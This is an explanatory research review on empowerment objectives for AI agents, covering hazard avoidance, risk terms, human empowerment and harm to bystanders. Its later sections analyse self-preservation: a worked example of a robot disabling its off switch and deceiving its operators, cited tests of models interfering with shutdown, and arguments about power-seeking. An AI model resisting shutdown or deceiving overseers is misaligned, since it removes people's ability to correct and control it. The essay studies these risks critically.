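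This assumes that the agent knows its motor can fail. If its model leaves this out, it will balance under either rule, at any discount factor. Tiomkin and colleagues also rely on the small-push approximation from the second section, which can miss a drop further away. Their controller knows the equations of motion and its motor never cuts out. The experiments therefore show that maximising empowerment can lead a controller to unstable states, but they don't show how an agent would behave if losing control were fatal.

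### Dangers the model leaves out

An agent calculates its empowerment from its model of the world, so a hazard affects the result only if the model contains it. If the model predicts 64 reachable states behind a door, an agent that can currently reach 8 will go through, even if there is a pit on the other side. Reward-driven agents have the same problem, and a penalty for failure doesn't solve it, because the agent can't expect a failure that its model rules out.

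Before the agent has met a hazard, its behaviour depends on what its model assumes about unfamiliar places. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) tested agents that had to learn such a model. Their grid world contains walls, fatal lava and slippery ice on which the agent can't control where it ends up. The agent starts in a corner and has to pass a bottleneck of walls and lava to reach the rest of the grid. It can turn left, turn right or move forward.

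One agent sought empowerment, which it calculated one step ahead and summed over time. Another sought information gain, a reward for actions that improve the agent's model. Mantiuk and colleagues ran each agent five times for 10,000 steps. The information seeker explored the most but often slipped from the ice into the lava, because it kept trying to predict the random movements on the ice. The empowerment maximiser stayed in its starting state and never died.

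The model's starting assumptions offer a simpler explanation for this apparently perfect hazard avoidance. Until the agent has tried an action in a state, the model treats every next state as equally likely. If the agent has tried none of its three actions there, the model predicts the same results for each, so the state scores zero. A single observation raises the probability of the observed result to about 99 per cent. A state in which the agent has seen its three actions lead to three different results therefore scores nearly log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

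This agent assigns an unexplored room the same low value as a pool of lava. It would have had the same reason to stay where it was without the lava, so its record of zero deaths is very weak evidence that it recognises danger.

Other models are built on the opposite assumption. Jung and colleagues designed an agent that learns its own model and treats unfamiliar states as if they offered perfect control, so it would be drawn to an unknown hazard. An agent that uses a neural network as its model might instead predict that lava behaves like the floor it has already seen, and would then neither seek nor avoid the lava. All three agents could use the same definition of empowerment.

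Mantiuk and colleagues also tested a version of Dreamer, an agent that learns its own representation of the world from images. When it sought empowerment, it explored the corner room where it started but never got through the bottleneck. In separate worlds without random events, it settled into what they call a "comfort zone", far from walls and lava or near its starting point. In worlds with randomly moving obstacles, it kept moving because standing still no longer kept its options open.

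Adding information gain to empowerment let the simple agent discover more states per death. It explored most of the grid and avoided the uncontrollable parts once it had recognised them. The improvement was smaller for Dreamer. Even the combined agent has to recognise a danger before it can avoid it. In these simulations it could learn from its own death because a new episode started afterwards, but a physical robot may not get a second attempt.

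### Does seeking control make an agent explore?

If empowerment made agents explore, they would at least discover hazards eventually. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2010 that empowerment doesn't make agents explore, because maximising it isn't the same as improving a model. Salge, Glackin and Polani later speculated that it might do so, since an agent needs an accurate model to control what it will perceive.

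*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) tested this on three small grid worlds. The agents earned a reward only when they completed the task, for instance by finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. A baseline agent received only this reward. A "curious" agent got an extra reward for observations that were hard for it to compress, which are usually unfamiliar ones. The third agent had two networks that predicted its next observation, but only one of them received the agent's action as an input. Its extra reward was the difference between the two networks' errors, which is large when the action strongly affects what happens next.

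The table gives the number of steps each agent took to master the task, averaged over ten runs. A run that never succeeded counts as 10 million steps.

| Task | Baseline | Curious agent | Empowerment-inspired agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three rooms with closed doors | 6.7 million | 0.33 million | 0.67 million |
| Find a key and unlock a door | 2.8 million | 1.2 million | 2.7 million |
| Fetch a key from a side room, then a ball from a locked one | 0.25 million | 0.28 million | 0.21 million |

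The first task supports the idea that a drive towards control helps an agent explore. The empowerment-inspired agent was ten times as fast as the baseline, though only half as fast as the curious agent. In the second task it was no faster than the baseline. In the third it was the fastest, but its lead over the baseline is doubtful because Massari and colleagues chose the direction of their one-sided tests after looking at the learning curves. Their p-value of 0.041 would be about 0.08 in a two-sided test.

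Their agent also differs from an empowerment maximiser in that it had an external goal, and its extra reward measured the influence of the actions it actually took rather than the most influence it could have had. Massari and colleagues need three further assumptions to connect this reward to empowerment, and they call their results preliminary. The tasks contained no deadly hazards, so we can't tell from them whether an agent that explores in this way would survive.

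A much broader comparison is less encouraging. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Dreamer with 24 different drives and no external reward, then tested how useful the resulting world models were for new tasks. They grouped the drives into curiosity, entropy (which favours rarely visited states) and competency (which includes empowerment and methods for learning distinguishable skills).

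Curiosity produced the best models overall. In simulated body-control tasks, many of the competency methods were better than random exploration. In Craftax, a faster version of the survival game Crafter, they gave no benefit when the agent had to learn from images.

Keller and colleagues suspect that the difficulty is estimating mutual information from complex observations. If they are right, the result may reflect the limits of current estimators more than empowerment itself. The result also covers a whole family of methods, most of which train an agent to use the control it has rather than seek states where it could have more. Training in Craftax lasted 5 million steps, whereas the SEE agents described earlier had a billion steps in Crafter and counted only their inventory. Still, an agent that models the game poorly is also likely to misjudge what can kill it.

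### Full control leaves little to learn from

The comfort zone may reflect a more general conflict between controlling the world and learning from it. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* defines an agent's plasticity as how much information flows from its observations to its later actions. Empowerment measures the flow in the other direction, from actions to later observations. An agent has no plasticity if it ignores everything it observes or acts purely at random.

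Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same stretch of time can't add up to more than a maximum set by the length of the stretch and the number of possible actions and observations. With two actions and two observations, the maximum is roughly 1 bit per step. If empowerment reaches the maximum, plasticity is zero, so nothing the agent observes can change its behaviour.

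Their example is a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at the far left, chance alone controls the light. The lever has more influence in each room further to the right, and in the last one the mouse has full control. An empowerment maximiser would go to the last room and stay there, so it would never notice if the odds behind the random lights slowly changed. If those odds also determined when the corridor was about to flood, the mouse would have given up its only source of warning.

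The flood is not part of the example, and Abel and colleagues only speculate about what their result means for safe agents. They suggest balancing the two quantities, because an agent needs enough plasticity to adapt and enough empowerment to influence its environment.

The theorem doesn't support a stronger conclusion, for three reasons. First, it limits the influence an agent actually exerts, whereas an empowerment maximiser seeks states in which it could exert a lot. An agent can have a powerful lever within reach but leave it alone and watch the light. Second, the limit applies to a single stretch of time, so an agent could alternate between observing and controlling. Third, plasticity is always zero in a deterministic world under this definition, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent learning where a fixed pool of lava lies, which is the kind of learning that Mantiuk and colleagues'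 agent failed to do.

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, a write-up of a discussion with Abel, Hadi adds that plasticity and empowerment conflict only near the limit, so an agent with little of either can increase both. Abel described effective exploration as first acting to produce varied results, then changing behaviour in response. He also reported a small experiment with two slot machines. Agents that started with pessimistic estimates stuck to one machine and had little influence on what they observed, while optimistic agents tried both. The agent that stayed in its corner had a similar problem, since its model gave every unknown state the lowest possible score.

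In the same discussion, the psychologist Alison Gopnik proposed that children seek gains in empowerment more than empowerment itself. Once they have mastered a toy, they get bored and move on to something they can't yet control. An agent with this motive would have a reason to leave situations it already controls, but it would also keep moving into those where its model is least reliable.

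## Does empowerment make a task-driven agent safer?

Adding empowerment to a task reward makes agents choose routes with more open space, and in one drone simulation it raised the success rate from 82 per cent to as much as 99 per cent. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulated navigation, and studies usually compare the agent with the same agent without the empowerment term. Nobody seems to have tested whether a simple penalty for crashing would work just as well.

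### What the weight trades off

The simplest combined objective adds empowerment to the reward at every step:

$$R(s,a)=r_{\text{task}}(s,a)+\beta\,\mathcal{E}(s)$$

The weight β sets how many points of reward the agent will give up to have one more bit of empowerment for one step. When β is 0, the agent pursues only its task reward, and when β is very large, it is practically an empowerment maximiser.

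For example, an agent might be able to reach a goal worth 1 point in two ways. A narrow passage takes 10 steps with 2 bits of empowerment at each, and a detour over open ground takes 20 steps with 4 bits at each. The episode ends at the goal, and the discount factor is 0.95. Adding up the discounted rewards gives three kinds of behaviour:

| β | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Below 0.0068 | Takes the narrow passage |
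| 0.0068 to 0.0125 | Takes the open route |
| Above 0.0125 | Stays on open ground and never goes to the goal |

The result in the last row occurs because the agent stops receiving empowerment once it reaches the goal. The goal gives 1 point once, while 4 bits per step forever are worth 4β/(1 − 0.95) = 80β, which is more than 1 if β is above 1/80. The range of β in which the agent is careful but still useful can therefore be narrow. Ordinary penalties have a similar problem. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, note that a robot reaching for a target may move recklessly if the penalty for collisions is low, while a high penalty can discourage it from exploring.

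### The double tunnel

Zhao and colleagues tried this objective on a ball in a square box, 20 units wide, with a thick wall across the middle. The wall has two tunnels, a narrow one in the middle that is closer to the goal and a wider one on the right. The ball can move up to half a unit in each direction per step, and an episode ends at the goal or after 200 steps. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal, plus β times its five-step empowerment.

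Empowerment is low in the narrow tunnel because the ball often bumps into the walls and travels less far than intended. The tunnel is also 10 units long, so five steps from the middle aren't enough to get out. As β increased, the trained agent more strongly preferred the wider route, although it took longer to reach the goal.

The result shows that the term can change an agent's route, but not that the new route is safer. A ball that hits a wall ends up at the wall's surface, and nothing in the box can damage or trap it. Zhao and colleagues call the narrow tunnel more dangerous because an agent with few options is less able to prevent undesirable futures. That argument is reasonable, but the only undesirable future here is arriving late, which the wider tunnel makes more likely. The evidence is a set of drawn paths, with no counts of how often the agent took each tunnel.

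### Options that still lead to the goal

A plain sum counts all of an agent's options, including those that are useless for its task. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, count only ways of acting that do well enough at the task on average:

$$\bar{\mathcal{E}}_n(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n\mid s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[Q(s,A_1,\dots,A_n)]\ge\bar Q_s$$

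Q is the expected return if the agent carries out the sequence and then does what is best for the task, and $\bar Q_s$ is the minimum average return. A modified Blahut-Arimoto algorithm solves the problem using a multiplier μ, which sets the weight of return relative to information. A high μ therefore has the same effect as a low β.

This measure can be low even in the middle of an open room. If the goal lies straight ahead, only one direction makes good progress, and a demanding standard rules out most of the others. An agent diagonal from the goal can take either of two directions without losing time, so it keeps more options. In a nine-by-nine grid, the average two-step empowerment was 1.93 bits with μ at 0. With μ at 128, the agent followed the optimal route, and most cells had almost no empowerment left.

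The agent's behaviour looked most like caution in a grid where the shortest route to the goal ran through a tunnel. With μ at 0.03, the agent stopped at the entrance. With μ at 0.04, it stopped one cell in, and with μ at 0.17, it went through to the goal. With low values of μ, it also stopped short of a goal at the edge of the grid, where walls would have limited its movement.

Part of this hesitation comes from the decision rule. When the agent scores a cell, it assumes that it will pursue the task as well as possible after the next few steps. At the tunnel entrance, it can therefore wait for one step, keep its options open and still expect to reach the goal soon. It makes the same calculation at every step, so it never leaves the entrance. Catenacci Volpi and Polani tried to base the values on what the agent would actually do, but the calculation oscillated and did not converge.

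They suggest that stopping makes sense for an agent whose goal may change. To test the value of keeping options open, they moved the goal to a random place after five to eight steps. In 10,000 simulations, an agent that had gone around a tunnel did no worse after the change than one that had taken the shortest route, and perhaps slightly better. They counted the return only after the goal moved, so the figures don't include how much return the detour would lose if the goal stayed where it was.

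Another experiment tested whether the agent would give up reward to avoid noise. The agent could reach one goal through cells where its moves went sideways 20 per cent of the time, instead of the usual 1 per cent. To reach another goal, it had to cross a cell that took 1.5 points off its score instead of 1. With μ at 10.2, it took the noisy route, which also had the best expected return. With μ at 6.7, it gave up the extra half point to avoid the noise. An agent with a task can therefore still avoid noise as an empowerment maximiser does, and the designer can set how much reward it will give up to do so by choosing μ.

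### A drone that keeps room to manoeuvre

The strongest evidence on safety comes from Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, because their agents can crash. They define space-time empowerment for vehicles that move continuously and without randomness. Channel capacity can't tell states apart in such a world, as noted earlier, so Daubt and Redder use the highest possible entropy of the vehicle's final state instead. Empowerment is then the logarithm of a volume:

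$$\mathcal{E}_T(x)=\log \lambda\big(\mathcal{R}_{T,\text{free}}(x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_{T,\text{free}}(x)$ is the set of states the vehicle can reach from x in time T without colliding, and λ is its volume. In practice, a program simulates a sample of manoeuvres and draws a boundary around all their end positions. It then subtracts the regions where the manoeuvres that collided would have ended.

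The vehicle's speed matters as well as its position. If a drone is flying sideways towards a wall, more of its possible manoeuvres end in a collision than if it were hovering in the same place. Daubt and Redder recommend setting T to the time the vehicle needs to stop from full speed. If T were much longer, every manoeuvre might end in a collision, and if it were much shorter, the measure would provide little information.

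Daubt and Redder multiply the task reward by empowerment instead of adding the two:

$$r(x)=e^{-d}\,\log\big(c\,\lambda(\mathcal{R}_{T,\text{free}}(x))\big)$$

The distance to the target in metres is d, and c is a positive number that the designer picks. A lower c makes the agent more careful. If a move halves the drone's reachable volume from 8 units to 4, it must also bring the drone closer to the target to keep the reward for that step the same, by 0.17 metres if c is 10, 0.41 metres if c is 1, and 0.69 metres if c is 0.5.

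The first test was a maze in which a ball could take a short, narrow path or a long, wide one. An agent trained only on the distance reward took the narrow path and collided more often, while the agent with the empowerment factor took the wide one. Daubt and Redder show the paths but don't count the collisions.

In the second test, a simulated drone had to fly around an obstacle whose size and position changed every episode. Its inputs were its velocity, the direction to the target, and readings from a laser scanner that detected walls. Daubt and Redder tested each trained drone on 100 maps.

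| Agent | Success rate | Average time to clear the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Distance reward only | 82% | 6.56 seconds |
| With empowerment, c = 10 | 89% | 6.91 seconds |
| With empowerment, c = 1 | 92% | 7.77 seconds |
| With empowerment, c = 0.5 | 99% | 7.63 seconds |

The drone with c at 0.5 also spent 86 per cent less time within 10 centimetres of an obstacle than the drone with only the distance reward. The table gives successes, but Daubt and Redder don't report how many of the failures were collisions.

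With 100 maps, the difference between 82 and 89 per cent could easily be chance, but the difference between 82 and 99 is too large for that. The reward may not have caused all of this larger difference, because Daubt and Redder describe only one trained drone for each setting, and two drones trained in the same way can differ. They acknowledge that the study lacks significance tests and comparisons with leading methods.

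The baseline had some incentive to avoid crashing, because a collision ended the episode and so prevented any later reward. But it had no explicit collision penalty, which is the first thing most designers would add.

The formula could also reward a crash, because the logarithm is negative when the reachable volume is below 1/c. (Daubt and Redder give this threshold as c, but 1/c follows from their formula and fits their finding that a lower c is safer.) A drone in a tight gap then loses points at every step, and crashing would end the losses. Ordinary empowerment never falls below zero, so it doesn't create this incentive. The 99 per cent success rate with c at 0.5 suggests that the incentive did no harm here, perhaps because the drone could soon earn more by flying out of the gap.

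### Is it a risk term under another name?

There is a good formal case that it is. If $\mathcal{E}_{\max}$ is the highest empowerment available anywhere, then

$$\beta\,\mathcal{E}(s)=\beta\,\mathcal{E}_{\max}-\beta\,\big(\mathcal{E}_{\max}-\mathcal{E}(s)\big)$$

The first part is the same in every state, so it affects only the agent's incentive to prolong or end an episode. The second part penalises the agent for any control it lacks, with a weight that the designer chooses.

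For a hazard that the agent can't influence, this charge is exactly a penalty on the probability of death. With K outcomes and a probability p of death, empowerment is (1 − p) log₂ K bits, as derived earlier, so the extra term equals

$$\beta\log_2 K-(\beta\log_2 K)\,p$$

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) uses a penalty of the same form. A classifier predicts the probability that the agent will end up in an unsafe state, and the reward falls by λ times that probability. With 64 outcomes and β = 0.5, the empowerment term acts like this penalty with λ = 3. On this view, the designer has just added a penalty for danger, calculated in an unusual way.

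The double tunnel is the best evidence for the opposite answer. The probability of failure is zero in both tunnels, so penalising it would not change the agent's route, however large the penalty, but the empowerment term did change it. An agent balancing above a deadly drop can also have more empowerment than one resting safely on the ground, so higher empowerment does not always mean a lower probability of failure.

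An empowerment term also needs less information about danger than the risk classifier, which can learn to recognise unsafe states only if someone has specified them. Empowerment falls when a robot's gripper jams or the robot drives into a dead end, even if nobody listed these as hazards. It doesn't require an estimate of how likely a failure is or how much the return might vary.

The second answer is closer to the truth for the ordinary empowerment term, because the term penalises loss of control, which only partly overlaps with risk. But the resulting caution isn't spontaneous, because somebody decided that the agent should value control and chose a weight that gives acceptable behaviour. C-STEP is nearer to a risk term, because its simulator must recognise collisions and its formula excludes them from the count of outcomes. Under the original definition, a crash that produced a distinct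 sensor reading would count as one more outcome.

Neither version makes the agent risk-averse about its task. At every value of β, the agent is indifferent between a certain 7 points and a gamble that averages 7, provided neither choice affects its later control.

### Methods that aim at caution directly

Explicit methods have been more successful at preventing violations outright in some tasks. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) compared three learners on tasks in which an agent had to reach a target without crossing a boundary. One had no protection, one had a reward that discouraged approaching the boundary, and one had a safety layer, which corrects unsafe actions before the agent takes them. The adjusted reward helped in some tasks but led to very poor returns in others. The learner with the safety layer had no violations. These tasks resemble the drone's, but the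 results come from different simulations, so the two success rates can't be compared.

A simpler method changes only the reward for states that end an episode. *ROSARL* (2023) looks for terminal rewards that minimise undesirable behaviour regardless of the original task reward. For the drone, this would mean penalising a collision and leaving the rest of the reward unchanged.

An agent can also become cautious because it is uncertain about its reward. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) trained agents to name handwritten digits. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one earned nothing, and asking for help always earned 0.25 points. They then showed the agents pictures of clothing. An agent with a single neural network asked for help less than 2 per cent of the time, because it usually expected at least one of the ten digits to earn more than asking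 for help would.

The cautious agent uses many networks trained on the same digits. Their predictions match for the reward for asking for help, which never varied, but differ for the reward for labelling a picture of a boot as any particular digit. The agent repeatedly draws 20 of these networks and improves its policy for the one that predicts the worst result, which is close to optimising the CVaR. When it had to decide about one picture at a time, it asked for help with 89 per cent of the clothing pictures but only about 2 per cent of ordinary digits, although nobody had told it that asking for help was safe. This method no longer produced caution when the networks were trained on only 1 per cent of the digits, because they hadn't learned that the reward for asking for help was reliable.

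In a driving simulation from the same work, obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training but later appeared on the road. Ordinary agents almost always drove at full speed. The cautious agents drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and were moving more slowly when they did hit one. Mohammedalamen and colleagues published a journal version of the work in 2025.

An empowerment term would not have helped in the digit task. The next picture is random whatever the agent answers, so its empowerment is always zero and no value of β gives it a reason to ask for help. In the driving task, hitting an obstacle loses points but doesn't stop the car, so empowerment gives no reason to avoid it either. Conversely, Mohammedalamen and colleagues' method can't handle some risks that empowerment can. They assume that the agent knows how its actions change the world and is unsure only about the reward,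 so their method can't respond to doubt about whether an icy road will make the car skid.

Language models offer a case where developers can specify the degree of caution in words. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if they always had one in front of them. They hope that a misaligned but risk-averse AI would prefer a modest payment for cooperating to a risky attempt at rebellion. The target is the exponential utility function mentioned in the first section:

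$$u(x)=-e^{-0.01x}$$

Here x is in dollars. An agent with this utility values an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing at about 38 dollars. It never values an even chance of a prize or nothing at more than about 69 dollars, however large the prize, whereas an empowerment maximiser has no such limit.

The training made the models considerably more risk-averse, though the effect varied. In new question formats, the best versions of two models chose the intended option in 90 and 95 per cent of cases, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained on worked examples. For the other two models, training on worked examples was as effective or more so. One model also became too cautious and refused every favourable gamble in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. All four developed a stronger preference for immediate reward, which Dhoot and colleagues hadn't intended.

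### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares empowerment with an explicit risk term on the same task. Zhao and colleagues vary β, Catenacci Volpi and Polani compare their agent with one that maximises return, and Daubt and Redder remove the empowerment factor.

Rifel (2025), in *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, proposes an experiment that would come close to testing this. Agents would first learn to balance a pendulum using either empowerment or explicit penalties near the boundaries, with different weights for each. In a second phase, a robot would move objects around a workspace with forbidden zones. Rifel also suggests penalising low empowerment heavily at the start of training, to prevent serious failures while the agent is least competent, and relaxing the penalty once it has learned basic safe skills.

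The proposal gives only expected results, so the benefit of starting with a high penalty is still a hypothesis. There is reason to doubt it when the agent has to learn its own model, because the penalty would be strongest when the empowerment estimates are worst. If unfamiliar places look worthless, the agent may not explore them, like the agent of Mantiuk and colleagues that never left its corner. This would be less of a problem with an accurate simulator like the one Daubt and Redder used.

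The drone task would suit a fair test. An experimenter could train one set of drones with a range of collision penalties and another with a range of values for c, then compare crash rates between drones that take equally long to pass the obstacle. Otherwise, the slower drones might look safer only because they are slow. The collision penalty should do well in this test, since the designer knows exactly which event to penalise. Empowerment would be more likely to outperform the penalty if the maps also contained traps that end no episode and carry no penalty, such as a dead end too narrow for the drone to turn around in.

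## Is an agent that protects its own control safe for others?

An agent that protects its own control is not generally safe for others. An empowerment maximiser avoids dangers to itself, but harm to other people lowers its score only if it reduces what the agent can do. The drive that keeps it away from lava also gives it a reason to stop people from switching it off. Several researchers have therefore proposed agents that maximise people's empowerment instead of their own. This removes the most direct conflict, but such an agent can still take control away from bystanders and may refuse to let anyone destroy it.

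### Why it would resist shutdown

A robot that is off can't influence anything, so permanent shutdown scores the same as death. While the robot is on, tools and resources raise its empowerment because they let it bring about more results. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) includes accumulating money and becoming the leader of a gang among the drives that empowerment was meant to unify. Other people count as a kind of tool when they do what the agent asks, and as noise when they act unpredictably and get in its way. The agent gives no separate value to what they could do for themselves.

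Suppose a robot can bring about 8 results alone, or 32 with the help of a person who carries out any of four requests. Its empowerment is then 3 bits without help and 5 with it. At each step there is a 1 per cent chance that the person switches the robot off for good. With the summed rule and a discount factor of 0.99, the robot's options are worth the following:

| What the robot does | Discounted total (bits) |
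|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone and keeps the help | about 251 |
| Disables the switch and loses the help | 300 |
| Disables the switch and keeps the help | 500 |

The robot disables the switch even if it loses the person's help by doing so. It does better still if the person doesn't find out, so it also has a reason to deceive them. None of the experiments described so far gave an empowerment maximiser an off switch, so this prediction comes from the formulas alone.

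### Does the design make a difference?

A short horizon helps a little. A greedy robot, which looks only one step ahead, leaves the switch alone because that gives it 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 bits, while disabling the switch and losing the help gives it 3 bits. Under the summed rule, the robot also leaves the switch alone if its discount factor is below about 0.985. But if it could disable the switch without losing the help, even the greedy robot would do so, because it would get 5 bits instead of 4.95.

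A long horizon can remove the robot's motive to resist being switched off. If it expects people to switch it off before the horizon ends, whatever it does, all its actions score zero. Like the starving agents of Guckelsberger and Polani, it then has no preference between cooperating and resisting until it discovers a way to stay on.

Temporary pauses are less of a threat to the robot. It would lose about 48 of its 500 bits in a single pause of ten steps, so it would accept the pause if the alternative were to lose the person's help for good.

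Narrowing the sensor limits how much the robot gains from resources. If the sensor registers only the positions of three cubes in a tray, more money or tools add nothing once the robot can put the cubes in every possible arrangement. But the robot still resists shutdown, because it can't move the cubes while it is off. It is also indifferent to damage outside the tray that doesn't affect its control of the cubes.

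Including people in what the agent senses could make things worse, because the agent would gain empowerment from a person it could push around, just as it did from the movable box on the grid in the first section.

Cooperation protects people better, since the robot in the example gains more from a willing helper than from a prisoner. However, the gain depends on how reliable the help is. If the person ignored half of the requests and did one of the four things at random instead, the help would add 0.45 bits rather than 2, and the robot would have a reason to make the person more obedient. Even if disabling the off switch meant losing a fully reliable helper, the robot would leave the switch alone only if the chance of shutdown were below about 0.7 per cent per step.

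### Power as an end and as a means

Reward-driven agents may resist shutdown too, but usually for a different reason. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) distinguishes an agent that stays on to achieve something else, such as fetching coffee, from one that values staying on for its own sake. The second kind can arise by accident. Suppose a person's final goal is for the agent to shut down, but the agent learns to value each step towards shutdown as if it were the goal. It could then collect value by taking such steps forever without shutting down.

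An empowerment maximiser is designed to treat control as an end in itself, so it never finishes its task. A coffee robot, by contrast, has no reason to stay on after the delivery if it gets no further reward. But the empowerment maximiser doesn't need control for any other project, so it may do very little once it has secured its options, like the hiker who stays on the peak. The danger to others comes mainly from how it acquires and defends those options.

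*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) explores the opposite design, an agent whose goal is its own shutdown. Even this agent might gather power if it couldn't shut itself down, possibly to gain that ability. Its designers would therefore have to ensure that any capability that let it gather dangerous power would lead to a quick shutdown before it did so. An empowerment maximiser would have reason to remove the same arrangement, because shutdown threatens its control.

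### Do artificial agents seek power by default?

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent that protects its own control is safe for others, but their dispute concerns power as a means. The usual argument is that power helps with almost any final goal, so we should expect capable agents to seek it even if we don't know their goals. Turner's theorem about keeping options open is one formal version of this argument.

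Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the argument. Turner and colleagues assume an agent that collects rewards over time, whereas Tarsney considers any finite decision tree and an agent that maximises expected utility over the final outcomes. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he draws the utility function at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. Power is then useful for most goals under several definitions, though how useful depends on the definition.

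But this often doesn't tell us what the agent will do, because we can't always say which of two options gives it more power. For example, one door might lead to a choice between two outcomes. Another might lead, with equal probability, to a choice among four outcomes or to a single fixed one. If only a few outcomes are good, the second door is better on average, because it offers more chances of finding one. If nearly all outcomes are good and a few are terrible, the first door is better, because the agent can almost always avoid the terrible ones. We would have to know something about the agent's goals to predict its choice. But we can predict that an empowerment maximiser would be indifferent, since both doors have an expected empowerment of 1 bit.

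Tarsney argues that predictions about an agent become more reliable when it has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. For example, if an agent choosing between two doors were offered a third that led to a free choice among all the outcomes, the third door would be at least as good as the others for every goal.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that we can't predict a catastrophe just from the fact that power is useful. Even if power would help many agents, they might not pursue it, and the claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently is much stronger still. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point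 about self-preservation. An assistant might stay on to finish a report, but if it also values obeying people, staying on against their wishes may not serve its goals as a whole.

Thorstad accepts that training may leave AI systems with somewhat wrong goals. For example, an agent that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. But a catastrophe would require an agent that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or that values some other goal so much that it outweighs this concern. Thorstad finds the evidence for such extreme cases weak. He points out that language models understand human values fairly well. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

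I don't find that example very reassuring, because an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a model will behave during a long task. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites tests in which some tool-using models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. However, it warns that when a model prefers to stay on in the paper's own scenarios, this doesn't show that the model is motivated by self-preservation.

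Tarsney and Thorstad disagree less than it may seem. Tarsney defends one premise of the argument for catastrophe but is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument, and Thorstad mainly disputes the steps after that premise.

Thorstad's objection doesn't apply to a pure empowerment maximiser, though. Other values keep him from robbing the bank, and this agent has none. It also seeks control whether or not control is useful for anything else. His question about degree still matters, because a robot that counts only cubes in a tray has little to gain from ruling the world. But the choice of horizon and sensor limits how much control it seeks, rather than any concern for the people it would rule.

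### Empowering people instead

Salge and Polani suggest that a robot should also maintain the empowerment of the person it works with. They start from Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. A robot can't easily apply such rules because words like "harm" are ambiguous even to lawyers. So Salge and Polani use empowerment to define three goals for the robot, which are to protect its human partner, respond to that person's actions and preserve itself. Injury and imprisonment both reduce what a person can do, so a robot that maintains the person's empowerment has a reason to prevent them. Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) contrasts this bottom-up approach with attempts to define ethical rules from the top down.

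Salge and Polani consider the usual kill switch too crude, because stopping a robot can do harm if it is carrying out a vital function or has to act to prevent damage. This is a fair criticism of relying on the switch alone, but it doesn't justify letting the robot decide when people may use it. Salge and Polani present their scenarios as a proof of principle, not a complete robot ethics.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, turned human empowerment into a training objective for an assistant. The assistant maximises

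$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,I(A^H_t;S_+\mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $A^H_t$ is the person's action at time t and S₊ is a state at a random later time. The assistant doesn't need to know the person's goals. It learns to predict future states with and without knowledge of the person's action, and earns more reward when that knowledge makes a larger difference. Because the formula uses the person's actual behaviour, it measures effective rather than potential empowerment.

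Myers and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently long horizon, the person's average reward is at least proportional to the square root of this score. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals cover all states evenly and that the person can eventually reach any state. If the second assumption has to hold from every state, it rules out death and other permanent losses, which are the cases where caution matters most. The guarantee also averages over many possible goals, so it doesn't protect a particular person's goal.

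In experiments with the cooking game Overcooked, the assistant worked with a simulated partner that imitated recorded human play, not with real people. In a cramped kitchen, an assistant using the new method scored 91 points, compared with 69 for one that acted at random and 39 for one that tried to infer the partner's reward. An earlier empowerment method, which measures how widely random behaviour spreads, scored only 5. A poor estimate of someone's empowerment can therefore make an assistant less helpful than one that acts at random. In the other two layouts, the new method scored 72 against 59 for random behaviour, and 8.4 against 6.0.

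Myers and colleagues mention the more basic problem that people often want to give up options. A family with a new child has fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop anyone from having children. They also warn that someone could reverse the sign of the objective and use it to make political opponents less powerful.

### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that empowers its user may ignore its effects on everyone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using randomly generated five-by-five grids with a user, a bystander, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander walk to goals that reappear elsewhere once reached, and the assistant helps the user by moving boxes. Yang and colleagues counted the bystander as disempowered if its three-step empowerment was lower with the trained assistant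 than with one that acted at random.

The experiment used 100 generated layouts for each level of ability. One type of assistant maximised the user's empowerment, while the other inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. The table gives the proportion of layouts in which each type disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
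|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
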